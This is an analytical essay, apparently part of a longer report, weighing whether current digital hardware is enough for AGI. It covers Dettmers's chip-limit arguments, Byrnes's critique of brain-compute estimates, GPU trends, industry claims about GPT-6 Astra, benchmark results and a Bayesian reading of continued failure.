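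Yet Hoefler, who agrees that moving data costs more than anything else, aims in the same slides to cut the cost of AI a thousandfold through smaller models and better data as well as cheaper hardware. Dettmers's own work gives some support to such a plan. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, from January 2026, he writes that research on efficiency was reaching diminishing returns, so he switched to programs that fix bugs in software. He started with a model with 8 billion parameters that solved almost none of the problems on a standard test. It kept misspelling function names, so he added a search for the nearest match, and the score rose to 7 per cent. Making sure that its commands ended properly raised the score to 14 per cent. Further changes of this kind, none of which involved better chips, raised it to 24 per cent, close to the 25 per cent scored by GPT-4o, a leading model of the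 time.

### What the brain adds

Dettmers's argument is about digital chips, which keep most of their memory apart from their arithmetic and are printed in thin layers on flat silicon. A brain has neither feature, so it could exist even if every limit he describes were real. The forum commenter's objection, that the human brain already shows general intelligence to be possible, therefore does not count against his argument.

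Dettmers had answered the objection around 2020. He agreed that brains achieve a very high density of computation on 20 watts, and called this their main advantage. But he argued that we could not manufacture anything like it, because silicon packed that densely would overheat. Even if someone solved the cooling, factories would still struggle to make memory with more than a few layers, and their tools are already close to physical limits. Growing a brain-like computer from living cells would require us to understand the brain protein by protein, and he thought our instruments were too large to measure so many tiny, tightly packed things.

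The claim about silicon is reasonable as a judgement about foreseeable factories. The claim that efficient biological computation is physically implausible goes too far, since a brain is an example of it. Embryos also build brains without anyone understanding the proteins involved. But engineers lack a way to make that growth produce a machine of their choosing, and the existence of brains does not show that they will find one.

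A computer doesn't need to be as dense as a brain, however, if it can be large. Dettmers replies that chips spread over a large area cannot work together well enough, because the speed of light is fixed and networks scale badly. But light is fast enough for running a system at human speed. A signal crosses a kilometre of optical fibre in about five microseconds, so it could cross 200 times in the one-millisecond time step of a typical neuron model.

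Traffic is a more serious problem. At 0.1 to 1 spike per neuron per second, the brain's 10¹¹ neurons produce 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ spikes a second. Five bytes are enough to identify the neuron that fired, so the messages total 50 to 500 gigabytes per second. In the worst case, each of the 1,250 H100s that would store the synapses has to receive every message. The usual network link for an H100 carries 50 gigabytes per second, which is just enough for the low estimate but only a tenth of what the high estimate requires. Putting neurons with many shared connections on the same chip would reduce the traffic. This engineering problem looks difficult, but not obviously impossible to solve.

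In his 2025 essay, Dettmers also uses the brain as evidence *for* a limit. He says humans have reached the physical limits of intelligence because a pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and her gut could not supply enough energy if they were larger. Even if this is right about human evolution, a limit on energy from digestion does not apply to data centres.

### The essay of 2015 and Byrnes's reply

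Dettmers first argued for a hardware limit in 2015, in the essay where he estimated the brain's computation at about 10²¹ FLOP/s. He thought even that figure was too low, and concluded that a technological singularity, meaning runaway growth of machine intelligence, was unlikely this century.

Steven Byrnes replied in 2021, criticizing Dettmers's estimate but not addressing his claims about the future of chips. Dettmers had reached the estimate by multiplying a series of numbers. For every neuron at every time step, he counted at least one operation for each combination of a synapse, a dendritic branch, one of the last five time steps at the synapse and one of the last five at the branch.

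Byrnes objected to multiplying the number of synapses by the number of branches, because most synapses are not on a given branch and there is no reason to do a separate calculation for a synapse and a branch it isn't on. A program can process every synapse, pass the totals to the branches, and then process the branches. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses and 200 branches, that takes 10,200 operations per step instead of two million.

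Similarly, he argued that a program can keep a few numbers that describe the neuron's present state and update them at each step, instead of using 25 operations to compare five past moments with five others. Finally, most synapses have received no spike for hundreds of milliseconds, which reduces the computation by another factor of ten or so. With all these changes, his total was about 50,000 times lower than Dettmers's.

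Byrnes asked readers not to treat the lower number as his own estimate of what the brain needs, and at the time he deferred to Carlsmith's report. His objections to the multiplication hold whatever the brain actually needs. They are weaker against the complications Dettmers had left out, such as proteins that process information inside the cell and neurons that switch genes on and off. Byrnes thought an AGI could do without most of this detail, but he called his reasons intuitions rather than a rigorous argument.

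### What has happened to chips since

Dettmers's claim that performance per cost peaked in 2018 is the easiest to check, and it is wrong when performance is measured in 16-bit FLOP/s. That year NVIDIA sold the DGX-2, a computer with 16 of its V100 chips, for about $400,000. It did 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 5 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar. A rack of 72 chips from the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, costs around $4 million, including its share of the data centre. *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, by Suleyman, gives the speed of one such chip, the B200, as more than 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The rack therefore does about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, seven times as much as the DGX-2. Both machines have the special multiplication circuits and both figures are for 16-bit numbers, so neither feature explains the gain.

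Performance per watt gives Dettmers more support. The table uses NVIDIA's specifications for whole machines, at maximum power and with 16-bit numbers.

| Machine | Year | FLOP/s per watt | Memory bandwidth per watt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DGX-2, with 16 V100s | 2018 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 gigabytes per second |
| DGX H100, with 8 H100s | 2022 | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2.6 gigabytes per second |
| Vera Rubin rack, with 72 Rubin GPUs | 2026 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 6.1 gigabytes per second |

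Arithmetic per watt rose about fourfold in the first four years and only about 1.6-fold in the next four. A Rubin GPU is four times as fast as an H100 mostly because it uses more power. NVIDIA now designs its chips mainly for lower precision, where the gains have been larger, but Dettmers would say that a company can make this sort of improvement only once.

Memory bandwidth per watt, by contrast, rose faster in the second period than in the first, and faster than arithmetic did. Dettmers had allowed that better memory was one of the few improvements left. Since he considers moving data the main constraint, progress there should matter more than a slowdown in arithmetic.

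In an older and bolder forecast, from around 2020, Dettmers expected chips to hit all the hard physical limits within a couple of years. He allowed for two more orders of magnitude of "capability" from hardware and another one or two from networks that scale better. The fastest NVIDIA chip of 2020, the A100, did 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s by Suleyman's figures, so a Rubin GPU is about 13 times as fast at the same precision. Training runs grew far more, by a factor of roughly 1,600, from about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest known run of 2025. If "capability" means training compute, developers passed the low end of his range, three orders of magnitude, within about five years. Most of the growth came from buying more chips, which he had expected the networks to prevent.

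### The window to the end of 2027

Dettmers more recently forecast one or two more years of scaling, and more than a year of that period remains. Construction has not slowed. In the autumn of 2026, SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that follows the chip industry, expected data centres to add 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 and counted 60 gigawatts under construction. At NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs per 100 megawatts, 50 gigawatts would be enough for 20 million of them, though much of the capacity will go to other chips and uses, and planned buildings can be late. SemiAnalysis was less confident about 2028, mainly because of a freeze on permits in Texas.

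AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from a group that writes scenarios about AI, predicted that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, almost exactly the period in which Dettmers expects scaling to end. Individual training runs have grown too. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, as the first known model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 if current trends continue.

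More computing power does not guarantee better models, though. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who helped to train a very large model at Microsoft, gives an example that favours Dettmers. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026), he writes that Microsoft and OpenAI built an enormous supercomputer to train the successor to GPT-4, used all of it, and got a model that "wasn't very good". He concludes that ever-larger machines for ever-larger models are not worth the cost. His account is evidence against making the cluster bigger, which is the largest factor in the example above, but weaker evidence against using computation in other ways, such as more training on tasks with checkable answers.

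Fu's claim that models lag behind the hardware helps explain the modest improvements of 2025, which made Dettmers suspect a plateau. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, pointed out that an NVIDIA server with eight older chips has 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of memory that all the chips can reach quickly, while a Blackwell rack has 14 to 20 terabytes. A large model runs much more cheaply on the racks, but there were too few of them to serve OpenAI's users. He therefore expected OpenAI to keep a smaller model as its main product until the middle or end of 2026. If he was right, the improvements were modest partly because hardware that already existed was in short supply.

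The plateau has not appeared since. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* treats the improvement from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 (2025) to its Mythos 5 (2026) as large enough to measure later progress by. It suggests that 2028 models might improve on 2026 models by about the same amount.

After that, even people who expect more progress than Dettmers are predicting a slowdown. The same article expects the computation for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from text, to grow only 11-fold between 2028 and 2031, or about 2.2-fold a year. *Slowdown After 2028* expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly once spending stops rising, some time between 2027 and 2029. The main reason is that companies have enlarged their training runs largely by spending more on each one. Once they can't increase spending any further, compute will grow only as fast as chips get cheaper.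 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined possible physical bottlenecks, including electricity, chip production and the delays in sending data between chips. It found that these would probably allow runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, 400 times the largest known run of 2025, if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

Dettmers may therefore be right about the direction but a few years early. By the end of 2027 it should be clear whether larger training runs still produce better models and whether improvements to racks have run out, as he predicted. His prediction will be hard to judge if developers keep improving their models in other ways, because he never specified how much progress would count as meaningful.

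### The missing lower bound

Even if Dettmers is right about all of it and chips never improve again, AGI is impossible on digital hardware only if it needs more than the largest working cluster of the best chips can deliver. Showing that it does would require a lower bound, an amount of computation or memory below which no program could have human-level intelligence. Nobody has a lower bound that exceeds what existing machines can do, and the 2025 essay does not offer a figure.

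Estimates based on the brain can't show that chips will fall short, because they estimate how much computation would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. The figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s in Dettmers's older essay is only what it would take to model neurons in one particular way. Even if it were a true minimum, 250,000 Rubin GPUs could reach it at their maximum speed, or 1.25 million at 20 per cent utilization. The larger number would need about three gigawatts, a small part of what SemiAnalysis expected the industry to add in 2027. Dettmers would have to show that so many chips could not work on one task, which is a different claim from saying that a single chip is near its limit.

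One commenter on Byrnes's reply suggested that a real lower bound might come from how much computation a person can simulate, rather than how much it takes to simulate a person. Someone with pen and paper can carry out a computer's instructions, perhaps one every few seconds, so anything that can do all that people do must be at least that fast. This bound is valid, but it is 15 orders of magnitude below Carlsmith's middle estimate, and even a pocket calculator would meet it.

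Memory gives a somewhat better bound. If a person can recite a telephone directory, a machine that matches them has to store it, and a list of unrelated numbers does not compress much. But a directory takes up only a few megabytes, and a phone has thousands of times more storage. A machine can also match some feats of memory with almost no storage. A person who recites 10,000 digits of pi has memorized them, but a computer can generate them with a program a few lines long.

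Stronger bounds would have to rule out every possible program, which is hard even for simple, precisely defined problems. Many computer scientists believe that some problems in NP require circuits of exponential size, but for unrestricted circuits, the best proofs show only that certain problems need a few times as many components as there are bits of input. "Everything a person can do" is much less precisely defined, so a useful bound for it is unlikely soon.

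The level of performance also has to stay fixed. Around 2020, Dettmers drew different conclusions from the same chip limits, depending on what counted as AGI. He required that an AGI make no "silly" mistakes that a competent person would avoid, and by that standard he thought classical computers would never succeed. He saw quantum computers as the only real possibility, most likely between 2035 and 2037. But if a system could make some stupid mistakes as long as it solved problems better than people on average, he largely agreed with a colleague's forecast of AGI on ordinary computers.

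A high hardware requirement could still matter a lot without making AGI impossible. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers a story in which an AI replaces human workers with robots that it controls remotely. Byrnes says this story would basically not work if each robot needed 10,000 high-end GPUs. AGIs could exist under those conditions, but not many of them.

Slower chips would also make it harder to find the program, as they would have for Stockfish's developers. If computing power grows quickly until about 2028 and much more slowly afterwards, so will the number of new things researchers can try. Someone who accepts Dettmers's view of hardware should therefore expect AGI either fairly soon or, if it has not arrived before growth slows, perhaps much later.

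## Reading the evidence from today's AI systems

On 31 October 2024, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether AGI was achievable with known hardware or would take something entirely different. His whole answer was "We believe it is achievable with current hardware" (AIwire, *Sam Altman Says No GPT-5 This Year in Reddit AMA*, 2024). That December, Nilay Patel of The Verge asked Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, whether he agreed. Suleyman said he didn't think AGI could be done on GB200s, then NVIDIA's newest product, but thought it would be plausible at some point in the next two to five generations of chips (Patel, *Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web browser*, 2024).

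The two men's answers to claim 3, that existing computers could run a human-level program, are too vague to contradict each other, although they look like opposites. Nothing since has shown that either was wrong.

### What Altman and Suleyman left open

Altman's claim has some content, though Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says AGI Is "Achievable With Current Hardware"*, called it "largely meaningless" and noted how unsettled the definition of AGI is. The Reddit user offered a choice between known hardware and something entirely different, and Altman chose the first, so he denied that AGI needs a new kind of machine, such as a quantum computer. He didn't say how many of the known machines it needs. Windows Central's *Sam Altman believes AGI is "achievable with current hardware"* set his answer beside a reported plan to spend $7 trillion on 36 chip factories and more data centres. The two are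 consistent if AGI needs an enormous number of ordinary chips.

Suleyman asked what "current hardware" meant, and Patel suggested anything within one or two generations. Suleyman then named the GB200 but didn't say how many. A GB200 combines two Blackwell GPUs with a conventional processor. Each GPU does about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, twice as many as an H100, but a company can often get a similar gain by buying twice as many of the older chip. If the work can be spread over more chips, "it can't be done on GB200s" has to mean that no affordable number of them would be enough. Suleyman may well have meant this, since he then said he expected performance per dollar to improve less steadily than before.

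Neither man said whether he meant training an AGI or running one, and Altman did not define AGI. Suleyman defined it as a general-purpose learning system that performs well in every environment where people can learn, including physical labour, and he said robotics was much of the reason for his scepticism. A system that could do every desk job would not meet that definition, so both men could be right if Altman meant only desk work.

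Both also had a stake in the answer. Patel mentioned reports that OpenAI could leave its deal with Microsoft once it achieved AGI, which gave Altman a reason to define AGI loosely and Microsoft a reason to define it strictly. Those motives have since weakened. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in September 2026 that the term "AGI" no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site.

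Brockman was launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, congratulated OpenAI and wrote "AGI has arrived". In the same post, quoted in the Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, he said OpenAI had trained Astra on "100K+" of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell NVLink72, the product family that Suleyman had ruled out.

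Huang's figure of 100,000 is much more likely to refer to GPUs, which would fill about 1,400 racks, than to complete systems, each of which is a rack of 72 GPUs. Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến* took him to mean complete systems, which would total 7.2 million GPUs. But it also reports that OpenAI had mentioned only "over 100,000 GPUs" at a site in Texas and had not named the type. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra* (Revell, 2026) also counts GPUs.

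Even if Huang is right that Astra is an AGI in some sense, it would not refute Suleyman's claim, because Astra operates computers and has not shown that it can do physical labour. Suleyman's forecast also isn't due yet. He allowed 18 to 24 months for each generation, so two to five generations from December 2024 end between December 2027 and December 2034. In Decoder's *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*, a second interview with Patel from June 2026, he still expects progress to come from more hardware. He says each tenfold increase in computation has brought a similar gain on benchmarks, and that the next few will probably bring parity with people on "many, many more tasks".

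### What would count as AGI, and how close systems are

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard closest to human-level intelligence as defined here. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", excluding physical skills and specialized professional know-how. Its test divides cognition into ten abilities worth ten points each, using a theory that psychologists developed from a century of human intelligence tests.

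| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Under this definition, only a score of 100 points counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions, points out that this one requires parity across the whole profile, so a system can't make up for a missing ability by being superhuman at mathematics. It also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it at every step or has to act on its own.

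The zero for storing memories means that GPT-5 could not learn something on Monday and still know it on Friday, as a new employee can. In 2024, Suleyman called this kind of memory an engineering issue that people already knew how to handle in software. He may be right, but GPT-5 came out the following year and still scored zero. On their website, Hendrycks and colleagues list totals for only these two models, so there is no comparable figure for Astra or its rivals.

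ARC-AGI-3 is a narrower test of how efficiently a system learns in unfamiliar situations. In each of its small game-like environments, the player has to explore, work out the rules and plan a way to win. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, describes it in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* as the "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation.

Astra scored 62.7 per cent or 99.9 per cent on it, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the standard harness lets the model keep notes of its own choosing. The other harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. Rival developers can't use this second harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, so the lower score,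 from the standard harness, is the fair one for comparing companies.

The higher score is more informative for judging hardware, because the question is whether any program reaches the level, and the software around the model is part of the program. Someone who had seen only the 62.7 per cent might have concluded that the machine couldn't do the remaining puzzles, when it lacked only a better way of keeping track of its own reasoning. If the software's designers had built in the solutions, however, the higher score would show only that the machine is enough to pass the test, not that it is enough for the learning the test is supposed to measure.

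ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. According to Diario TI, the foundation says that saturating its benchmark does not prove that a system is an AGI, because the benchmark's environments have fixed mechanisms and goals and don't reproduce the complexity of the real world.

Other definitions are based on work. A familiar one requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) lists among the things that Astra has not shown. Stricter versions require expert-level performance in every occupation. No person could meet that standard, so the brain is not an existence proof for it. A brain shows that one physical system can do what one person does, but a machine with the expertise of a whole workforce would have to hold much more knowledge.

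How much more depends on how much information a person's knowledge takes up. On Byrnes's original estimate of 12.5 gigabytes per person, experts in 1,000 occupations would together know at most 12.5 terabytes, which would fit in the fast memory of a single Blackwell rack. On his later limit of 100 gigabytes, it would take five to seven racks. So if Byrnes is roughly right, writing software that meets this standard would be far harder than providing enough hardware.

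Leading systems are some way from meeting it. Huxiu reports that the length of job a system can handle alone falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent. It also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests without thinking and lost $62,000 in four months. (New shops with human managers lose money too, but most managers know when the rent is due.)

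### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

The best argument that AGI exists is about the word "general". The writer Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers trained every earlier landmark system for a particular purpose, such as reading digits, playing Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. Developers trained language models for a purpose too, but the models could respond to an almost unlimited range of requests. In Sloan's view, this is the generality people were waiting for, and it existed before Astra.

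Astra makes the argument stronger. The same model writes software, operates ordinary computer programs and solves research-level mathematics problems. Live Science reports that in unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 environments, it needed 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than human solvers on average. According to Diario TI, analysts at the research firm Forrester classify it as an early form of competent AGI because it learns, collaborates and builds tools, though they concede that it learns only within a session, collaborates unreliably and needs close supervision.

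Supporters can also answer the complaint about memory by pointing to Henry Molaison, who could hardly form new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953 but still scored above average on intelligence tests. Nobody concluded that he had stopped being generally intelligent. But Molaison needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. If the standard is doing the range of cognitive tasks that people can do, someone who can't remember last week fails many of them, including most jobs.

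The case against Astra rests mainly on such gaps. Huxiu adds that Astra invents useful notations while exploring an unfamiliar environment, then discards them, so it can't build on them in the next task. The AGI Society, in a review that Diario TI summarizes, concludes that the published evidence does not yet show Astra is an AGI. The society distinguishes abilities that Astra lacks from those nobody has tested.

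Some of the other objections are weaker. Huxiu argues that the disagreement shows AGI has not arrived, since the argument would stop if a system had crossed the threshold. But people who use different thresholds would disagree about almost any system. Blockchain.News' *Latest Analysis* (2026), citing Forbes, reports that in February 2026 Altman said OpenAI had "basically built AGI", while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, thought nobody was anywhere close. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models, so the two men were probably disagreeing about the standard more than about what the models could do. Another test, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, is that AGI is the point where "you can trust the output without checking". This is too strict, because most people's work doesn't pass it either.

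The announcements from industry add little evidence. Brockman said people might look back on this time, and perhaps this model, as when AGI was created. Bauschard calls this a historical claim rather than a measured result for Astra. Huang, who declared that AGI had arrived, sells AI chips and ended his post by saying that 400,000 more GPUs were about to come online. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'* notes that he had made the same declaration before.

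The case against calling Astra an AGI is stronger under the definition used here, because much of what people do involves learning from experience over weeks and months. But someone who defines AGI only by the variety of tasks a system can attempt could reasonably call Astra one.

### If a system qualifies

Suppose everyone came to agree that Astra is an AGI. The cluster that trained it would then be sufficient hardware, because training a model involves running it. If Huang is right about the chips, that cluster can do about

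100,000 GPUs × 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

This is 200,000 times Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, so it would not show whether that estimate is right. A much smaller machine can presumably run the finished model. If a single rack is enough, the figure falls to 72 × 2 × 10¹⁵, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, slightly above the top of his main range.

OpenAI's price for Astra's output gives a rough idea of how much of a machine each copy uses. The Tribune lists it as $50 per million tokens. A copy writing at an assumed 50 tokens a second would produce 180,000 tokens an hour, for $9. At $2.65 an hour each, $9 rents about 3.4 H100s for an hour. Together they can do 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is only a few times Carlsmith's middle figure. If the price covers OpenAI's costs, each copy uses no more hardware than that while it writes. But the price depends on many customers sharing the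 machine, and a copy running alone would need far more of it. OpenAI may also be selling at a loss.

Agreement on Astra would also establish claim 4, since people would have found the program with the resources they had. Later versions would probably need much less hardware, as happened with chess programs.

If someone accepts Astra as an AGI because of the variety of tasks it can do, that would not show that the hardware running it is enough to meet a higher standard, such as learning on the job for years.

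### If no system qualifies

Even if Astra and its rivals are not AGIs, their success proves that their hardware is enough for the many things they can now do. According to the Tribune, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software, where it took about 40 minutes per task.

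These results are stronger evidence coming from one model than they would be from separate programs, because the model's hardware must have enough memory for all its abilities together. It is still unclear whether the abilities the model lacks need a bigger machine.

For unreliability, the answer depends on the job. Suppose a system succeeds in half its attempts at some task, and someone can check the result. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is

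1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94 per cent,

so four times the computation turns an unreliable system into a fairly reliable one. This works for a program that either runs or crashes. It doesn't work for a shopkeeper's decision to approve a holiday, because nobody can check the decision in time. It also fails if the 50 per cent is an average over tasks that the system always completes and tasks that it never does. Repeating the second kind only wastes electricity, and the remedy is a better program.

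Long-term learning has a clearer link to hardware. Constant learning might double or triple the FLOP/s a system needs, but memory could be the bigger constraint, because each copy would have to store what it alone had learned. If a million copies each stored 12.5 gigabytes, they would need 12.5 million gigabytes in total, about the memory of 43,000 Rubin GPUs. Much of this data could stay on cheaper, slower drives until a copy needed it. Each copy needs little extra memory, so this affects how many such systems the world could run, but hardly affects whether one could exist.

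So closing the known gaps doesn't seem to require a far larger machine. But nobody has yet programmed the missing abilities, and another obstacle may appear once someone tries.

### What continued failure shows

Each year without AGI is some evidence that the hardware is insufficient. Bayes's rule can be used to calculate how much that evidence should raise the probability that it is insufficient. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of the true probabilities.

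Suppose someone starts out 70 per cent confident that present hardware is sufficient. If it is sufficient, they think there was a 60 per cent chance that nobody would have succeeded yet, because the program is hard to find. If it is insufficient, the chance of no success is 100 per cent. Seeing no success, they should now have a confidence of

(0.7 × 0.6) ÷ (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.42 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 58 per cent.

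The failure has lowered their estimate by 12 points. The result depends mostly on the 60 per cent, which represents how thoroughly people have searched for the program.

| Chance of no success yet, if the hardware is sufficient | Confidence that it is sufficient, after no success |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | 70% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 10% | 19% |

In the top row, people have barely started looking for a program that works, so their failure to find one is hardly any evidence that the hardware is inadequate. By the bottom row, they have tried nearly everything plausible, and inadequate hardware becomes the likely explanation. Chess on PCs belonged near the top of the table in the mid-1990s, about ten years before a good enough program appeared.

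It is hard to say which row fits AI today. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars, which points towards the lower rows. But they have so far trained only dozens of models on the largest machines, and most of those are variations on one design. GB200s in particular have had less than two years of heavy use.

The similarity of the designs matters because repeated failures of one design are not independent evidence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that scaling up language models alone would not produce human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. He was criticizing the program, and he could be right on hardware that is more than sufficient. Suppose that, if the hardware is sufficient, there is a 50 per cent chance that no language model can be an AGI. Then the chance of no success, if people try only language models, never drops below 50 per cent,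 however long they continue. The confidence in the example can't fall below

(0.7 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 54 per cent.

Only attempts with other kinds of program could lower it further.

The calculation so far also assumes that there has definitely been no success. A person who gives Astra some chance of meeting their standard should average the two cases. With the original numbers, a 20 per cent chance that it qualifies gives

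0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 58 ≈ 67 per cent.

If there is a 28 per cent chance that someone has succeeded, confidence returns to 70 per cent, because the possibility of success exactly offsets the evidence from failure. This averaging is valid for doubts about what Astra can do, but it doesn't help someone who hasn't decided what AGI means, because "sufficient hardware" then has no fixed meaning either.

Counting everything short of AGI as a failure also discards most of the evidence. Today a single model can do a great many human tasks, though it still lacks some abilities. Suppose this outcome had a 50 per cent chance if the hardware is sufficient and a 25 per cent chance if it isn't, because hardware that was too small would probably have left more abilities missing by now. Confidence that the hardware is sufficient then rises from 70 to 82 per cent. A sceptic can reply that the outcome is equally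 likely either way, which would leave confidence at 70 per cent. To lower it, the sceptic would have to argue that the outcome is more likely on hardware that is too small, for example by showing that the missing abilities are the ones that need the most memory or computation.
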